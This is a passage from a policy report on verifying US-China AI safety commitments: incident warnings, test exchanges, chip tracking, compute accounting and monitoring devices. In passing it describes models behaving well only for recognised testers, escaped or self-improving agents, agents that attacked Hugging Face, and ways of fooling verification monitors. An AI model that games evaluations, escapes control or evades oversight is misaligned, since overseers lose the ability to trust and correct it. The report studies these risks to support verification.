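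The fear of copying is probably exaggerated for a small, supervised test, because distillation usually takes many outputs and a few hundred answers would give a Chinese developer little to train on. The stronger objection is that the testers would learn what the model can do for a hacker and, if they tried hard enough, how to get past its safeguards. A government that considers the model too dangerous for its own public will not want a rival to learn these things.

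The institutes could exchange tests instead of models. The Shanghai laboratory would send CAISI a set of tasks, and CAISI would ask an American developer for permission to run them on an unreleased model. CAISI would tell the laboratory only whether the model had crossed an agreed line, perhaps one like the laboratory's yellow line. The laboratory would do the same for CAISI with a Chinese model whose weights were not yet public.

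Each side would have to trust the other's answer, at least until they found a way to check it. The United States might gain more from this exchange than it expects, because CAISI currently tests Chinese models mostly after their release, when a warning comes too late to keep a dangerous one off the internet.

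## Checking whether the other side keeps its commitments

If CAISI told the Shanghai AI Laboratory that an unreleased American model had failed the laboratory's tasks, the laboratory could not tell whether CAISI had run the tasks. Most other promises between the two governments would also be hard to verify. The institutes could check a few with their existing resources, but checking others would require inspectors in data centres or hardware that nobody has built yet.

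### Evidence of a breach

The table sorts five possible commitments by the evidence that would prove one side had broken them. The entries are inferences from each body's current powers and contacts.

| Commitment | Proof of a breach | What CAISI or CNCERT sees at home | What it could credibly show | What needs more than the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the other side of AI incidents | An incident that the government knew about and kept quiet | Whatever companies and victims report | Very little, since nobody can show that nothing happened | Victims, outside researchers or spies who find hidden incidents |
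| Test models before release | A release without tests, or false results | CAISI: models from five developers. CNCERT: what the CAC passes on | Dated test reports and logs | Secure hardware to show that the company released the model it tested |
| Keep dangerous models from non-state groups | A gang or terrorist group with a model it should not have | Companies' security reports, if they share them | Its rules on who may use a model | Intelligence on thefts |
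| Keep humans in military decisions | An operation that no person approved | Nothing | Nothing | Access to military systems, or a source inside them |
| Limit training or AI research | A training run above the limit, or a banned experiment | At most, what known data centres declare | Chip counts and power records, if companies agree | Inspectors, monitoring devices, whistleblowers and satellites |

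Testing before release is the easiest commitment to document. CAISI could send CNCERT a hash of its test report before a model came out, and the report itself afterwards. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. If the report matched the hash, CNCERT would know that it was written before the release, though not whether the tests were any good. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions a similar idea, in which developers would keep a signed ledger of their code that inspectors could audit later.

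Publishing a dangerous model's weights would break the promise to keep such models from criminals and terrorists, and everyone would know within hours. Theft is much harder to detect, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, reported that Beijing had sent officials from the CAC and the NDRC to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Those officials could tell Washington what limits they had set, but that would not show whether a model had leaked.

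Neither institute could check Bessent's account of human control over military operations. A log might show that an officer approved a strike, but not whether the officer had time to think about it. Even the methods that researchers propose for large data centres might not help, because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, small AI systems may be enough for many narrow military uses.

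### Why silence proves little

How much CAISI could learn from China's silence depends on how often China would report an incident. Suppose that a notifiable incident has a 20% chance of happening in China in any quarter, and that China would report half of them. If a quarter passes in silence, either nothing happened, which had an 80% chance, or something happened and China hid it, which had a 10% chance. CAISI should then put the probability of a hidden incident at

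0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 11%

If China would report only one incident in ten, the chance of a hidden one rises to 18%, and the answer becomes

0.18 / (0.80 + 0.18) ≈ 18%

So silence from a very secretive government should barely move CAISI's estimate from its initial 20%. Silence from a fairly open government is stronger evidence, but CAISI would first have to know which kind of government it was dealing with, and silence is poor evidence of that too. If CAISI began by thinking the two kinds equally likely, a year without a message would raise the probability that the government was the secretive kind only from 50% to 58%.

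Outsiders can help expose concealed incidents. Suppose victims, researchers and journalists find 40% of the incidents that China conceals, and each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that five concealed incidents all stay hidden is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so at least one comes out about 92% of the time. This would make habitual concealment risky. However, at the rates in the example, even the secretive government would take about seven years to conceal five incidents. The discoveries may also not be independent, because a government that has learned to hide one laboratory accident will probably hide the next in the same way, which would lower the chance of exposure.

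An incident is easier to check when it has a victim who can speak freely. Hugging Face chose to publish what the OpenAI agents had done to it, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, sometimes wonders what would have happened if it hadn't, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. An accident that never leaves a company's own network has no outside victim to report it.

A late warning can also look like one that was deliberately withheld. OpenAI warned the Australian agency 84 days after the Medicare breach. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have suspected that Washington had known throughout the delay. To prove that Washington had violated its duty to notify, Beijing would have to show what American officials knew and when, which it could hardly do without spying on them. If Washington had not known, it would find that just as hard to prove.

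### Models that outsiders can and cannot test

If a Chinese developer announced that its open-weight model could not help someone make a pathogen, CAISI or anyone else with enough computers could test the model after its release, without relying on CNCERT or the developer. This works only for models that companies publish. Baker and colleagues list several things that outsiders would miss by examining only public products. A company or government could run a powerful model privately, for example for hacking or unsafe research. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make the model behave well for them. Testing also might not reveal how the developer trained the model, which some commitments would cover.

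This gap may be growing. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users. That would help keep those models from criminals, and so could help Beijing keep one promise. But CAISI would no longer be able to test the models without asking, which could make another promise harder to check.

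Checking models that stay inside a company would require someone with inside access. According to The Indian Express, Amodei has proposed an independent evaluator with an employee's access to the laboratory and the training process. Neither country requires this today. If both did, each institute could share its own evaluators' findings, but the other side would still be relying on people the first government had allowed in. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the point that developers' reports on themselves do not replace outside oversight, which also applies to governments' reports on themselves.

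### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have once before judged each other's compliance with a technical agreement without inspectors. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property and give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying.

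The two sides also promised to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and, where appropriate, to share updates on their investigations. A ministerial dialogue was to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Obama said that the United States did not hack for commercial gain, according to his administration's published papers (2015). Spetalnick and Martina (2015) reported in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that he also threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who continued hacking.

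The best-known evidence on compliance came from FireEye, an American company that investigated break-ins for its customers. Its data went back to early 2013 and covered 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Over the whole period it counted 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them in the United States (The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016)). It recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016 (FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016)). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)).

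It is hard to credit the agreement between Obama and Xi for the decline in Chinese hacking, because FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before their summit. It offers several other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, while his campaign against corruption discouraged officials from using state resources for private jobs. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking groups. Washington had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was considering sanctions by the time of the summit. Some in the Obama administration took the decline as proof that their methods had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

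These explanations are compatible. Xi may have found it easy to promise something he already wanted for his own reasons, and the threat of sanctions may have persuaded him to say so publicly. But we cannot use the figures to separate the effect of the promise from that of the threat.

They also don't show full compliance. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Lawfare, a legal and security website, noted that the victims included American semiconductor firms. To prove a breach, Washington would have needed to show that the Chinese government was behind an intrusion and that it meant to help a company. But the logs would look much the same if a government stole a chip design for its army. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it saw, so some of the decline may have come from hackers becoming more careful.

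American officials later concluded that China had broken the promise. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing from technology companies in association with the MSS, and officials cited the 2015 agreement. China denied the accusation.

A newer dispute concerns distillation, which the 2015 terms do not mention. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". China called this groundless. Even if the agencies are right, knowing about a company's conduct may not amount to supporting it.

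The hacking agreement had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Victims of violations had logs, and FireEye had more than two years of figures from before the agreement. Nobody has comparable figures for AI incidents. If CAISI and CNCERT started their monthly summaries of near misses now, they would at least have a baseline, although each side would supply its own numbers.

### The six layers

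The technical proposals mostly concern a more ambitious agreement that limits how companies train or use their largest models. Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the American think tank RAND, set out the fullest scheme, based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. They consider only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, because smaller projects would be much harder to check without intruding on ordinary computer users.

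In their scheme, companies first declare, confidentially, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The other side then has four things to check:

- whether the companies really did the work they declared;
- whether that work followed the rules, for instance whether a model passed the required tests;
- whether the declared clusters also did other, undeclared work;
- whether anyone has large clusters that they did not declare.

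A government that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, the government would build a hidden cluster, and the whole system would have about a 20% chance of catching it.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence. A full version of any one layer could cover all four checks, so using several would give some protection if one failed. The last column of the table gives the loss of secrecy from each layer, inferred from what that layer records.

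| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips run only approved system software and record traces of their work | Early versions exist, but a skilled attacker could probably defeat them | Very high, unless the records stay sealed |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs design and testing | Very high, for the same reason |
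| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much the chips did, and a secure cluster repeats some of the work | Needs research and a cluster that both sides trust | Low for power readings, high for repeated work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches through a protected channel | Could start soon | Moderate, if reports cover only breaches |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Could start soon | Moderate, since people may say too much |
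| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | No agreed limit |

The first layer depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then keep signed records of what the chip does. But each government would worry about a back door in a chip designed by the other side. Baker and colleagues list methods for scanning chips to see whether they match their published designs, but these methods still need work.

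A related feature, Confidential Computing, could solve the Shanghai laboratory's problem with CAISI. The laboratory would encrypt its test questions, the American developer would encrypt its model, and both would inspect the testing program in advance. The hardware would then unlock the questions and the model only for that program, run the test and sign the result. The laboratory might see only "pass" or "fail". Lawfare has described how such computation could let the two countries check compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried some of the technology with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

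A trial among friendly parties is a much easier test than one between the United States and China. A determined government could probably break current versions of the method, and both countries would have a strong motive to try. For now, the institutes could use the method on open-weight models and harmless questions, where a leak would do them no harm.

The second and third layers could work with existing chips, though the strongest network taps would need new hardware alongside the chips. The third layer relies on a method researchers call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 5 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 20 million chip-hours of permitted work, the remaining 1.6 million would be too few for a banned run, but if they could account for only 15 million,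 the remaining 6.6 million would be enough. Inspectors would need measurements good enough to keep the unexplained remainder small, but they would not need to watch every hour.

The three layers that rely on people are simpler, but they work badly when few people know about a breach and those people are loyal. An engineer in Beijing who reported a secret project to Washington could be prosecuted for spying, and an engineer in California who reported one to Beijing would face much the same risk. CAISI and CNCERT should stay out of this work, because CNCERT would have little reason to answer CAISI's warnings frankly if it suspected CAISI of recruiting its engineers.

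Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that states will probably still be able to get around its technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Finding the chips and ruling out a training run

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how, under a US-China agreement, each government could locate the other's AI chips, make sure that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that test results are genuine.

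The low-technology way to locate chips is to have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. This could start immediately, but each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, into some of its most valuable buildings.

A chip could instead prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. If it answers within four milliseconds, it cannot be more than 600 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but possible with existing technology, and as non-invasive. It reveals a chip's location but nothing about the computations it runs. However, the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and the method fails if someone steals that key.

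Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each set and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but they would be very inefficient at training a large model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would still need regular access to the building.

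A more elaborate proposal puts a secure processor next to each AI chip. It could record what is in the chip's memory and control which other chips it talks to, and its casing might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years. In summer 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing suitable taps as an unsolved task. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. Others would still have to use those records to work out whether the chips had followed the rules.

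All these methods deal with chips whose location is known. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and found much less attention to hidden chips than to known ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China but could not identify the companies that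 owned them.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that, a data centre starts to look like any other building. This limitation would be acceptable for an agreement that covered only the very largest training runs, but not for a ban on AI research.

### Limits on research

Some researchers want both governments to stop the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and ban research that would make frontier models more capable. Without the research ban, better algorithms would gradually let companies do more with the chips they were still allowed to use. Scher's 2026 paper examines how to check compliance with that ban.

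Scher cites a discouraging study of the algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations, less than a thousandth of what a satellite can reliably find. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people can push the frontier forward, few enough for governments to know who many of them are.

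Scher lists 28 mechanisms, a few of which would prevent breaches more than detect them. They fall into four groups.

| Target | Main mechanisms | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, searches and sting operations | Governments already use most of them | High for searches and spying |
| Known laboratories | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, advance review of research plans, signed statements from staff | Mixed: statements could start now, but code review needs safeguards | High, since reviewers handle the laboratory's methods |
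| Known chips | Review of training runs for new methods, scanning of models' inputs and outputs, limits on which models may run | Most need research | High without sealed computing |
| Spread of dangerous tools | Keeping algorithms, data and models that can do AI research out of the wrong hands | Partly in use, but hard to enforce | Low, since it keeps secrets in |

Scher has most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence for detecting secret projects. Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI might also have to offer asylum to the informant's family. The precedent for searches is weaker, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice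 inspection of any site in another member's territory.

At known laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and experiment logs and report only possible breaches to inspectors. This would protect more secrets than letting foreign engineers read everything. But inspectors would need to know that the laboratory had submitted all its code, and that nobody had found a way to make the system miss breaches. Resident auditors are a less technical option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but they work for the same country as the plant's owners, which makes them much easier to accept than foreign auditors would be.

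Signed statements are the cheapest way to check compliance. Five or more employees from different parts of a company would regularly declare that the company was doing no banned research. A government running a secret project could easily find five people to sign falsely, so the statements would mainly deter ordinary companies.

The most useful check on known chips may be to look for unfamiliar methods in large training runs. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would want a big data centre to make full use of it. If inspectors reviewed every large run on known chips, the team could not easily use the algorithm there, though it could still use it on hidden chips.

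Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI may make it worse. As long as human experts do most of the research, a secret project has to recruit some of them, and their absence or conversations may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs little besides chips. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also doesn't cover a government that decides to break the ban itself.

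Scher acknowledges that many of these tools would be dangerous if misused. For example, software that monitors every AI researcher for banned experiments could also be used to identify those who hold banned opinions.

### Whether a narrow promise needs checking

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, thinks none of this can work with China. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was arguing against an agreement to slow down, and his case against that kind of agreement is strong at present, because a government that secretly kept training could gain a large lead over one that stopped. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, is more hopeful about a pact between rivals, but also considers restraint rational only if each side is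 confident that the other is constrained too.

A duty to notify is different, because a country gains little by breaking it. If China hid an accident, it would avoid some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The United States would miss a warning, but it would not have had one without the agreement either. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to work this way too. They interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a case where neither government's restraint depended on the other's. If a country would test its models anyway, its rival has less need to check that it does.

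The argument weakens as each side has to give up more to keep its commitments. A company that skips three months of testing can release its model three months earlier, and its government may be tempted to ignore the violation. A government can also gain more than it seems from hiding an accident, especially if the escaped AI agent belonged to its military or a spy agency.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues against signing promises that nobody can check, and cites two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed worse, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street fears that an AI agreement would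 similarly hold back the honest side, and argues that AI has no measurable equivalent of a battleship's tonnage.

The naval treaty is a poor example of unverified promises because Japan left it openly. The biological weapons case is much closer, but the Soviet Union was hiding weapons that might have helped it in a war, and hiding a laboratory accident brings no comparable advantage. R Street itself supports crisis channels and voluntary norms. Chips are a partial equivalent to naval tonnage because inspectors can count them, though the same number of chips does more each year as algorithms improve.

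R Street's worry about false confidence still applies to a narrow agreement. If CNCERT sent no warnings for two years, an American official might tell Congress that Chinese laboratories were having no serious accidents. The lack of warnings would not support that claim. Notifications would be useful when they came, but American and Chinese hospitals should watch their networks as carefully as they would without the channel.

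A promise can help to expose bad behaviour even if nobody checks whether it is kept. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that when confidence-building measures establish what each side expects, a departure from them can serve as an early warning. Suppose China had promised to report escaped agents, and Hugging Face's Chinese equivalent then exposed one that Beijing had known about but not reported. Washington would learn that Beijing had broken its promise, whereas it could infer less from Beijing's silence if China had never agreed to report.

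People on both sides have shown some interest in better verification tools. The newsletter amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on technology for pacing AI development. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discussed checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how the two countries might develop them together.

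CAISI and CNCERT could contribute to that research without waiting for an agreement on training. Baker and colleagues suggest trials involving AI safety institutes and a NIST contest to break the proposed systems. The two bodies could begin with a single monitoring device attached to a few old chips running a public model. Engineers from CNCERT, and then from CAISI, would try to fool it. If either team succeeded, both governments would learn of the flaw before relying on the device.

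## Writing a narrow agreement that both governments would sign

Neither government can yet check whether the other is limiting its AI development, so for now the promises worth signing are those whose breach would be obvious or would do little harm. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that the countries that signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 made a similar choice. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which others could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which others could not. Many experts want an AI agreement to do more, and some doubt that Washington should sign anything.

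### Slowing the frontier

The most ambitious proposals would slow AI development itself. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. According to The New Indian Express, he described four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. He does not expect to reach the top level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants American law to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and wants Washington to seek coordination with China without loosening export controls. In a footnote he welcomed the incident channel.

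Altman backed Amodei's plan within days, saying that the shift towards safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In October he told OpenAI's staff that he wanted an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. He also said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while everyone waited for an agreement, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which cited The Information.

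Altman and Brockman's 30 November essay proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would give inspectors a number to check, but a Chinese laboratory would have to let someone measure it.

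Neither government wants to slow down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September. Bessent said on 8 September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank pointed out that, taken literally, this objection would disappear if China agreed to pause, and urged American officials to ask China whether it would.

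Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace.

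Chan (2026) suggests in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they think AI that could escape human control by improving itself is still far away. Chan adds that these companies are behind and want to catch up.

But Gong also wants mandatory incident reporting. He told the forum that the two governments should put the channel into operation by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents to report. He and Amodei disagree about how fast AI should advance, but both support exchanging warnings.

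### Working in parallel

MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange without concessions, in which technical experts would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks and perhaps promise to call each other if something urgent happened. Triolo hoped the two sides could define red lines on matters such as AI-run cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next phase and advise against seeking even shared norms.

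Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects the most important decisions to happen inside each country. He values talks mainly because they show whether the other side's officials understand a risk, since understanding is hard to fake through a long technical discussion. He would also share some safety techniques with a rival. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

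This approach suits testing, because each country can improve its tests on its own schedule. It suits warnings less well, because staff at the two desks have to follow the same procedure at the same time. Warnings therefore need a short written agreement, even if nothing else does.

Scholars at Tsinghua University would start with cooperation against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. She suggests that the two governments agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. For crisis communication, she would first set up emergency contact points at the relevant agencies and leave more ambitious mechanisms for later.

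A survey supports her choice of first subject. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks by feasibility and value. One group had taken part in official US-China dialogues, and the other worked on unofficial talks about AI safety. Misuse by non-state groups and the risk of AI helping to make biological or other weapons were among the subjects with the best combined scores. But the former officials were evidently more skeptical, and gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software.

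At the other extreme, Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would set up a permanent body to meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and cover everything from nuclear command to unemployment. Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism and drafted the plan with OpenAI's Astra model, doubts it is politically possible. Its breadth is also a problem, because a dispute about any one subject could hold up the warnings.

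### The case against a deal

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the fullest case against an agreement. He thinks that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire concludes that China would almost certainly refuse a meaningful limit on its AI, and that if it did accept one, nobody could verify it and China would probably break it.

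He would still allow talks if they covered only safety and Washington applied "maximum pressure" at the same time. He estimates that much tighter chip controls could extend the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate seriously.

McGuire's argument is strong against a speed limit but much weaker against an exchange of warnings, which would not stop China from catching up and which China could break without gaining any lead. His remedy is also uncertain. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at Belgium's KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leading country pauses while the other sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. McGuire might reply that a large American lead would frighten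 Beijing, but fear of American power is different from fear of losing control of AI and could just as easily persuade Beijing to spend more.

Kimmel reports that American hawks also object that China may use drawn-out talks to delay changes it dislikes. Even a narrow agreement could lead to such a delay if American officials postponed a chip rule for fear of losing the channel. Congress would quickly suspect this, given the House Homeland Security Committee's complaints about copying.

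### What each side wants and fears

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Washington would like China to review its companies' models before release, because Chinese companies gain time to catch up if only American models are reviewed. Keeping a dangerous model from criminals also does little good if they can get an equivalent one from the other country. In September, Bessent described a more modest plan, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The two sides would first open an incident line, then define protocols for uncontrollable agents and for cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups.

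Beijing has its own reasons to want warnings. The Center for American Progress suspects that Communist Party leaders think they have Chinese laboratories under control and worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. This is a guess, but the events of July would give them good reason to think so. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power.

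Beijing's greatest fear is that an agreement would be used to contain China. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that safety could become another way to hold back Chinese technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts also worry that joint tests could turn into spying on Chinese companies, and that a pact between two powers could weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Another worry is that Congress or a later president could abandon the agreement, or use it to accuse China of failing to comply.

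Because of these fears, a draft has to put the same duties on both sides. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchanges but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that Washington had written alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It would also help if the Chinese government said what it wants. Xiao admits that it had not publicly set out an agenda by early September, which let the Americans shape much of it.

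ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that American critics fear Beijing would use the talks mainly as a pretext to complain about the many export controls.

### Chips, distillation and access to models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable for all users. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that by mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still reserved Mythos 5 for approved American users. The June order applied to all foreigners, so Beijing could not say that Washington had singled it out.

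In September, the NSA and others accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation, according to The Straits Times. China denied the accusations. Xiao writes that Bessent, who leads the AI talks, had earlier floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, citing data security and supply-chain risks, according to Global Times (2026). On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, put into effect a rule on remote access to chips. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). McGuire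 had listed remote access among the loopholes he wanted closed.

China has retaliated in kind. The China National Vulnerability Database, which CNCERT runs, said that Anthropic's Claude contained a backdoor, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. CAISI and CNCERT are each close to a dispute of their own.

None of this has stopped the presidents from meeting. The distillation charges came 12 days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York, and the two governments still announced the channel that month. The later disputes may have done more harm, since no follow-up meeting on AI seems to have taken place in Shenzhen, but nobody has publicly blamed them for this.

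Trading chips for safety commitments could give both governments something they value, since Washington wants China to be more careful with AI and Beijing wants chips. Sheehan thinks it would fail because a government that improved safety only as a concession would do it half-heartedly. He would walk away if such a trade were all Chinese officials wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chips and open-weight models out of the talks.

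Linking warnings to other issues also gives an agreement more ways to fail. If warnings had to wait for settlements on chips, distillation and model access, and each settlement independently had an even chance, all three would succeed only one time in eight. In practice, progress on one might help the others. Both countries already have reason to want warnings, so neither should need to make concessions to get them. A limit on China's AI development would be different, because China would be giving up its chance to catch up. It is hard to see why it would do that without getting chips or something equally valuable in return.

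Keeping AI warnings separate from trade will take some work, because the same people handle both. China's Commerce Ministry says the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times. Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This is sensible as an informal courtesy, though Washington plainly did not extend it in November. Making it a formal promise would let Beijing delay a chip rule by scheduling a meeting, and Congress would be right to object. Taking the warning desks out of the trade talks altogether would protect them better.

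### A draft in seven clauses

The draft below was written for this report and draws on the proposals and precedents discussed so far. Neither government has endorsed it. It would be a political memorandum, not a treaty, so it would not need the Senate's approval. Both governments would publish the same text in English and Chinese, with a line explaining that "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" mean the same thing.

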